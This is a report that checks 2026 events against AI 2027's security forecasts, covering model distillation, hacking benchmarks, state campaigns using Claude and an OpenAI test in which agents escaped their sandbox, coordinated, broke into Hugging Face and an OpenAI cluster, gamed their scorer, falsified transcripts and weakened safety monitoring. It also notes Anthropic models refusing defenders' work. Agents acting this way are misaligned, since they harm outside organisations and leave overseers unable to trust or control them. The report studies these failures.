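Chinese officials have answered the accusations in general terms. After Kratsios's memo, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." (Associated Press story carried by WYSU, 2026). It also denied such accusations and said Beijing takes the protection of intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in a June letter, had not answered questions from the Global Times when the Chinese state newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

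That article gives the fullest case for the Chinese side. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the newspaper that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" and keep its monopoly. Three months later Anthropic accused SenseTime too, so Tian was not neutral. But he was right that the technique is common. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

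The dispute is therefore about permission. In February Anthropic complained that the three companies had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China. That is a breach of contract, and most of what the companies took was answers that Claude gives any paying customer. Some officials and newspapers call it espionage, which blurs the difference between this and Linwei Ding's theft of documents that Google kept secret. The hidden reasoning is closer to a secret, because Anthropic had tried to withhold it. The resellers also opened accounts with stolen payment cards and used stolen access keys, which can't be excused on the grounds that "everyone distils".

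The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered the copying. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on to Anthropic are some evidence against close government supervision, since a government running the campaigns would hardly want Anthropic to receive military surveillance data.

The American case is weakest on how much the copying helped. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale reflects the effort the companies put in, and measuring the benefit would require comparing models trained with and without the copied data. Anthropic wrote that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and used this to argue for limits on chip exports, which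 it has long supported. Its argument that copying at scale needs advanced chips is only half right. The copier needs its own chips to train the new model, but the American model's answers come from American data centres.

### What copying does to the motive for theft

In *AI 2027*, China gets American technology through "constant low-level poaching of algorithmic secrets" and then a single theft of Agent-2's weights. Distillation resembles the poaching because it is cheap and constant, but it copies a model's behavior rather than the methods used to build it. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that Chinese companies would keep taking technology from American ones, but it left out the best documented way of doing so. Like state hacking through public models, this is an omission and gets no verdict. This omission is harder to excuse, because Sacks had accused DeepSeek of distillation about two months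 before publication.

Copying can provide some of what a theft would, such as AI help with research. Alibaba used Claude through fraudulent accounts to help build training environments and study new model designs, without stealing the model or buying chips to run it. Copying also keeps up with new releases, as MiniMax showed, while a stolen model becomes outdated.

These advantages weaken the motive to steal the weights of a model that is already on sale. They hardly affect the motive for the theft in AI 2027, because OpenBrain never sells Agent-2, so copiers can't query it. The real equivalent is Mythos, which Anthropic keeps from the public and has seen no attempts to distil. Copying also doesn't remove the motive to steal algorithmic secrets, since a developer with few chips still needs to know how to train models efficiently.

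Better defences against copying could make stealing a model's weights more attractive, as Anthropic expected in its August risk report. Since February, the company has made Claude's reasoning harder to extract and has begun to require proof of identity from suspicious accounts. A thief with the weights could read the full reasoning and generate as many answers as its chips allowed.

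## 2026: AI hacking ability against the forecast's scores

The hacking ability that Zhipu tried to copy from Fable is one of the few things in the security forecast that outsiders can measure. Dean expected OpenBrain's best model to solve 80% of the Cybench competition tasks in December 2025 and all of them a year later, and its hacking horizon to grow from 50 minutes to 5 hours over that year. Companies, researchers and the British and American governments have since published enough results to check the Cybench predictions and roughly estimate the horizon.

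### Cybench

The best published Cybench score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Most models scored below 25% in late 2024, and the steepest rise came in the second half of 2025. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives a score of about 82% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Opus 4.5 earned that score with one attempt at each task, while Dean's forecast allowed ten. An AI that solves a task on half its attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. His forecast was also for companies' internal models, not public ones. For both reasons, 82% probably understates what a company could have achieved under his conditions. But Anthropic ran only a subset of the 40 tasks, and if it left out the hardest ones, the score is too high.

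Dean's remaining condition was that the AI must not cost more than the people it replaces. Nobody has published that comparison for Cybench, but other tests suggest that the cost was low. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task on one set of hacking tasks that it solved every time. That is cheap compared with an expert's pay for all but the shortest jobs. The forecast for December 2025 is therefore met.

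By spring 2026, Cybench had become too easy to be useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, essentially saturates Cybench with one attempt per task. A model can saturate a benchmark at slightly below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty tasks that even a perfect hacker could not reliably solve. Dean had expected a full score in December 2026, so saturation came about eight months early.

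Models also cheat on hacking tests, which can inflate their scores. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined used forbidden shortcuts, at rates ranging from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If cheating inflated Cybench scores by a similar amount, it would explain only a small part of their rise since 2024.

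### From scores to hours

AISI also publishes a measure that resembles Dean's hacking horizon. It estimated how long each of its self-contained hacking tasks would take an expert, and timed people on more than a third of them. It then uses a model's results to calculate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

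In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Dean's figures imply nearly the same rate. Growth from 10 to 50 minutes during 2025 is a doubling every 5.2 months, and from 50 minutes to 5 hours during 2026 is a doubling every 4.6 months. Peters found about 5 months using other benchmarks, though all his data on longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

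It is harder to check whether the horizon reached the length Dean forecast. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task would take an expert about 12 hours. Dividing by five, as Dean did with competition times, gives 2.4 hours.

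That figure could be too low, because the models might also succeed at harder tasks, which AISI does not have. It could also be too high, because AISI measured single experts, and a top team of five, as in Dean's definition, would finish sooner.

### Simulated networks

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated computer networks that AISI built to test AI on longer attacks. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The AI starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. The second, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

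No model had finished either attack before Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an early version took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The early version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer version, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

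Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. A model with a true success rate of 45% would score three or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more in another quarter. The newer version's success at Cooling Tower, which every other model had failed, is better evidence that it is stronger.

The scores also depend on how many tokens AISI allows the models to use. It allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit. An attempt of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. Dean's cost condition would allow much more spending, so AISI's results probably understate the models' horizons by his standard.

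The company network gives another rough estimate of the horizon. Five experts who split the 20 hours of work perfectly would need 4 hours, and the newer Mythos Preview succeeded more than half the time. If the network were typical of real targets, the model's horizon would have been about 4 hours in spring 2026. But AISI built the network to have a way through, and dividing by five to allow for this gives 48 minutes. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months until December, these estimates would grow to about 13 hours and 2.6 hours.

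Dean's 5 hours lies between them. The verdict on the horizon is "not observable", because nobody has timed top five-person teams on a representative set of real hacking tasks and then given the same tasks to an AI. The evidence is compatible with the forecast and gives no reason to think the forecast was much too high.

### Tests without defenders

The most common objection to these results is that nobody was defending the networks. AISI's simulations have no security staff, no software that blocks attacks and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* makes the same point about GPT-5.5.

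Defenders would also slow down human hackers, though. Dean's horizon compares an AI with people doing the same task, so leaving out defenders distorts the comparison only if they slow the AI more than they slow people.

Some evidence suggests they would. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A skilled human team would try to stay hidden, but a model in AISI's tests gains nothing by doing so. The paper adds that the campaigns seen so far used familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and that AI does not yet get attackers into organisations that handle these basics well.

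Two research projects have tested AI attackers against defences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks of 6 and 30 computers and gave the AI attackers an hour. Opus 4.6 and a small model built to run on a company's own equipment were equally good at keeping the attackers from their targets, but their costs differed substantially. If this holds in real networks, defenders may not need the most expensive model. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), leading AI systems got past the protection on individual computers by altering their attack code.

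GTG-1002 broke into several real organisations in 2025 with a weaker model than Mythos Preview. In July 2026 an AI agent in one of AISI's tests tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) credits a human maintainer with stopping it. Live defenders matter, but an attacker like GTG-1002 can fail against most of its targets and still break into some. The objection is therefore strongest for well-defended targets and does little to weaken the conclusion that AI can take over poorly protected networks.

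### What Mythos Preview found

Epoch AI separately judged Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them, both of which attackers need. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI said they were relying on tests of the early version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

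No benchmark could show how much better the model was at finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at the results of Project Glasswing by counting the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations made public. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 average in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May.

Several organisations that used the model found it useful. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

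Mythos Preview flagged five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, but only one was real, and it was minor. The maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and the organisations looked much harder for flaws than before, so the sharp rise in published flaws does not prove that Mythos Preview is much better at finding them. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Outsiders have confirmed that the model is a large advance in exploiting flaws and that the project found many real ones, but they have not shown that it finds many more than older models would for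 the same money.

### HAWK

In July 2026 Anthropic published another result from Mythos Preview, this time in cryptography. HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed so that even a quantum computer could not forge signatures, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Working with one researcher, Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. HAWK was not in use, so the attack endangered no real systems.

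The designers' withdrawal makes this one of the best confirmed results about AI's hacking ability. Two objections to the other tests also don't apply here, because an algorithm has no live defenders to evade and, unlike in a competition, nobody knew in advance that a solution existed. But the work was mathematical research, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could move through a company's network unnoticed. One success also isn't enough to estimate how often the model would fail on similar problems.

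The cost comes to nearly $1,700 an hour, much more than an expert earns. Whether that meets Dean's cost condition depends on how long a human team would have needed to find the attack. The experts who reviewed HAWK had not found it in two years.

### Is Mythos Preview already Agent-2?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded only the scenario's hacking claims for late 2025, when Agent-1 is already a good hacker. They thought AI seemed very strong at assisting human hackers, but that it was unclear how good it was on its own. This fit the evidence at the time, since people had approved the critical steps in the GTG-1002 campaign and no model had completed either of AISI's simulated attacks. Two months later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network without help, which showed that AI could hack weakly defended networks on its own.

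In April 2026 an independent tracker of 53 AI 2027 predictions listed one as coming true about a year early. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days by itself, and the tracker's author argued that the scenario had expected this of Agent-2 in early 2027. The author also thought that, more widely, security risks were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to produce them. For example, AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on a leading programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a retrospective from the same month, also found that parts of the forecast had started to come true.

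The tracker's "year" is slightly too long, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine to ten months before the story shows what Agent-2 can do. Agent-2 can also do more than find zero-days. OpenBrain finds that it might be able to survive undetected outside the company, whereas AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not require the model to hide.

AI 2027 predicts that in February 2027 Agent-2 will be slightly worse than the best human hackers, but that OpenBrain will be able to run thousands of copies at once. Hacking at that kind of scale was already possible in 2026. At Opus 4.6's price, a thousand attempts on AISI's company network would cost about $85,000, well within the $1 million budget that RAND gives a criminal syndicate. It is less certain that AI had nearly matched the best human hackers. Mozilla's opinion and the HAWK attack suggest that Mythos Preview is close to their level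 at finding and exploiting flaws, while the experience with curl suggests a smaller advance over older tools.

AI 2027 forecasts Agent-2's full set of abilities for early 2027. An existing model matched its ability to exploit software flaws early, but public tests have not yet shown whether that model could also operate undetected in a well-defended network.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

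Dean expected Chinese AI to stay behind American AI at hacking but to narrow the gap. He gave DeepCent a horizon of 12 minutes in December 2025, slightly above OpenBrain's 10 minutes a year earlier, which put DeepCent about 11 months behind. For December 2026 he gave DeepCent 2 hours and OpenBrain 5 hours, a lag of about 6 months at OpenBrain's rate of growth.

The best public comparison is with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The ones strongest at hacking come from Chinese companies. The table's forecast lags are calculated from Dean's horizons, and its measured lags compare open-weight models with closed models that companies had already released.

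| Estimate | Period or date | Models behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | December 2025 | DeepCent's best | about 11 months |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Leading open-weight models | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Forecast | December 2026 | DeepCent's best | about 6 months |

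AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 hacking tasks and ten at the simulated company network. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

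Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was further from the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, put it significantly below the newest closed models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 took over the company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. It never got full control of the target program in 41 tests based on real browser flaws, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results from them.

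Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the October estimate of six to seven months, which is very close to the forecast. The forecast for the gap counts as met, with the reservation that Dean was comparing the best models inside companies. Both American and Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models than the ones in these tests.

If open-weight models continue to lag by six to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview's April scores in October or November 2026. AISI warned that it could not tell from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jump. If one does by then, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview will have delayed wide access to that level of hacking ability by little more than half a year, and nobody will be able to withdraw the open-weight model or monitor its users.

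Models below that level are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had fixed in its published code but not yet in the version people use. The model produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So for this kind of flaw, a downloadable model could outpace defenders several months before Agent-2's copies do in AI 2027.

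## July 2026: OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face

OpenAI, like AISI, tests how well its models can hack. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

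About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt arrived at these figures after six days in OpenAI's offices and published them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research. Both organizations study AI safety. The three researchers estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

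The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The "package server" is an internal computer from which the agents could fetch software they needed for their tasks.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another on the package server and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this |
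| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package server | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet, set up a new message board, took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | Nobody at OpenAI stepped in |
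| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and then named itself publicly |

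At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, collected passwords and keys for internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from their first command on one server to administrator access in several parts of the company's systems. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). People attacking a company by hand couldn't sustain that many failures.

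Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left a program open to the internet (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*). The agents used that program as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not break into Modal itself.

Hugging Face's defenders first turned to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for help, but the models refused much of the work because of their safeguards. The attacking agents had no such safeguards. The defenders then switched to a downloadable model from Zhipu, the company that Fable's safeguards had kept from copying Fable's hacking ability.

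### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. One team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the information did not reach the people who later ran the security response. On 27 June responders traced an alert to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that the agents had administrator control of the server. OpenAI rebuilt it and brought it back early on 6 July, and the agents were on the internet again within two days.

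OpenAI also has AI monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It ran them on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on this test. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. Its technical report says some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have". The evidence better supports "should have", since OpenAI had already found the agents in control of one of its servers before it restarted the test. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face only well after someone had alerted the FBI.

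### What the agents were after

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had gone to great lengths to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, the outside investigators reported that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead looking for information about the scoring program, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task without using the intended flaw. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the text.

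OpenAI's own summary supports this account and adds that its version of the scorer made no such check. Breaking into another company had no effect on the agents' scores.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It later found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for similar cheating during training, and that this cheating had become more common as training went on.

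Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and left the message board. Others noted that it was outside their task and took part anyway. One stopped because it had no authorisation, then resumed when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was always about deceiving the scorer, not people. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered entries in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both can be true only if OpenAI's monitors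 use a different record from the one it gave the investigators.

### What the published accounts leave out

Outsiders had pressed OpenAI for details since July. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. When the technical report came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore broke rules they had been given, although the prompt's exact wording remains unpublished.

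The independent investigation had limits of its own. OpenAI set the period it covered, which ended on 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the text. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could not run that model. They had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledged that they couldn't rule out that it had deceived them.

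The investigation did not cover the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which is the most important limit on using it to judge the forecast. The public account of the events of 19 July comes from OpenAI, with help from CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI's side had hired. The basic facts are credible because OpenAI described a serious failure despite its interest in making its control over its own machines look better than it was.

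### Other agents that broke out

OpenAI called the July incident an outlier and attributed it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Other cases make that explanation less convincing.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026), so a hacking test can't explain its behaviour. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at the delay, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026)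 reports that OpenAI's agents may have compromised three other government systems.

OpenAI's agents also used a German-language programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which agents exchanged advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent directed the others to a backup. The advice on hiding from monitors fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that the agents in the July incident made few attempts to evade human reviewers, although different agents may have been involved.

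By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October it described two more, ABC News reported. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it.

In the weeks after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents ignored what their users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These counts can't show which company's agents are the most dangerous, because a company that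 searches its records carefully will find and disclose more cases.

Governments responded mostly by asking for information. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over a company's internal tests, even when the agents get out.

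### Was this partial subversion?

Dean gave OpenBrain's AI a 1% chance of partial subversion in December 2026 if it tried. His summary defines success as controlling enough computers to run unmonitored work without people knowing. The July incident fits this definition well. The agents could run their own commands on OpenAI's package server from late June until 5 July, and OpenAI's responders didn't know that the agents had administrator control until the end. From 8 July the agents ran a large joint project that nobody at OpenAI was following. On 19 July they gained administrator control of the cluster, which let them start new work on it. They could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

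OpenAI had records of the agents' work but failed to read them. One objection is that the work was therefore not "unmonitored", because OpenAI could have seen it. This matters for how easily a company could prevent another incident, but Dean's summary concerns only whether people knew. A better objection is that the agents mostly worked on computers OpenAI had assigned to them. OpenAI has not reported that they ran any AI models on the machines they took over, and those machines supported tests, while Dean was concerned with the data centres that run the AI itself.

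The definition in the body of Dean's supplement is stricter, because it requires that people be unable to regain control without shutting the computers down. By that definition, the evidence is mostly against subversion. Within hours of the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff were deleting 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and ending work they had started. The company rebuilt the whole cluster, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, but it chose those measures while it could still shut the systems down itself. The best evidence for subversion is the failed clean-up of 5 July, when removing the agents' access to one server did not keep them out.

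By the summary's definition, partial subversion counts as early. Dean's odds of success rise from 30% in August 2027 to 80% in December, passing 50% around October, about fifteen months after the incident. By the stricter definition, partial subversion is not yet due, and neither is full subversion, in which the AI also controls the switches.

A single success doesn't prove that Dean's 1% figure was wrong. If the June and July takeovers both count, a 1% chance would produce two successes in about 200 attempts on average. Whether the agents made that many attempts depends on whether the 1,200 agents on the message board count as 1,200 attempts or as one attempt by a group that shared everything it learned. If they count as one, Dean's figure is much too low.

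*AI 2027* makes no numerical prediction about anything like what the agents did to Hugging Face. The closest part of its scenario is a January 2027 finding that Agent-2 might be able to survive on hacked servers outside the company. The July agents broke out and hacked another company's servers in pursuit of a test score, and nothing in their published reasoning suggests that they were trying to survive.

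### Did a model copy its own weights?

OpenAI reported that the agents took passwords, keys, code and test data, but it has reported no case of a model copying its own weights out of the company. One of the larger files the agents downloaded was 731 megabytes. Dean assumed that a leading model in December 2026 would be 8 terabytes, about 11,000 times as large. A copy of the weights would not have helped the agents pass their test, so the fact that they didn't take one is only weak evidence that they couldn't have.

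The agents' administrator access on 19 July might have brought them closer to the weights, but OpenAI hasn't said how well the cluster was separated from the systems that store them. Afterwards it moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and began re-encrypting them. It is too early to judge the self-exfiltration forecast, because Dean put the chance of success below 1% for December 2026 and at only 30% a year later.

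### The experts' condition

The security professionals Dean polled thought an AI would need a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 working hours, by Dean's conversion, to take control of its own server. The July agents took control of the machine they were running on with a horizon that was probably far shorter. The higher of the two rough estimates for the best models of December 2026 is 13 hours, less than a two-hundredth of what the professionals thought necessary.

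But the question was about an AI in an SL4 data centre, one that can withstand a typical operation by a foreign intelligence agency. OpenAI's test environment was far below that level. Thousands of agents shared one package server, and the staff on call let a test continue after an alert. The July 2026 break-in therefore did not test the experts' condition.

The weakness is in how Dean used their answer, because he lowered the odds of success where he expected security above SL4 but did not describe raising them where he expected it to be lower. His own table puts OpenBrain's weights at only 3.3 in December 2026. The poll also asked about a single AI, whereas in July hundreds of agents shared their findings, so one could continue where another had run out of time. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. The outside investigators thought that even a long-running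 agent of similar ability could not have achieved some of the results alone.

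## 2026: state campaigns disclosed after the first case

State-linked hackers were deliberately using AI agents to break into networks in the same months that OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. Anthropic described some of the state-linked operations in its September 2026 misuse report, which also covers the distillation campaigns. The report's hacking cases date from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve suspected state groups, criminals and a political activist. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse.

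### Drone makers, embassies and hotel Wi-Fi

The best-supported state case involves a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. It mainly targeted Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and companies that make military drones or their parts. It also targeted European ministries, embassies and think tanks. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations. That understates the total unless it excludes organisations that the group only scanned, because the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone.

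Claude researched targets, set up the phishing operation, ran commands inside victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time by identifying a piece of malware, because the hackers then had to rework it by hand. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now rework malware faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". The campaign was still discovered, and Microsoft had already described part of it when Anthropic's report came out.

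People chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built, which revealed an unannounced product. It broke into at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to send guests to servers that tried to infect their devices. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

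Anthropic said only that its findings were consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Still, the attribution is better supported than the one in the GTG-1002 case, where Anthropic claimed high confidence but nobody else published evidence. Microsoft had connected the hotel operation to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. Microsoft also found that AI had helped with a significant part of the group's work, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). The two companies' findings are not fully independent, since Anthropic cites Microsoft, but each company could see things the other could not. Anthropic also published technical indicators, which critics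 had said were missing from its GTG-1002 report.

### Undergraduates in Changsha

Anthropic calls the second group, GTG-10007, an espionage operation, but the evidence that a state ran it is weak. Anthropic named no sponsor. The operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The group collected military doctrine and defence news, which fits a state's interests, but it also hacked Chinese companies, which fits less well. Contractors, or students building a portfolio, could have produced the same evidence.

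The group targeted about 50 organisations, including schools, energy companies and government agencies in several countries. A lead AI agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The group's main project was finding flaws in security software, and it confirmed several previously unknown ones in its own lab. Another workflow, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not be real, since only one of the five flaws that Mythos Preview reported in curl was. Thirteen unsupervised agents also collected public material on a schedule, including from US military websites.

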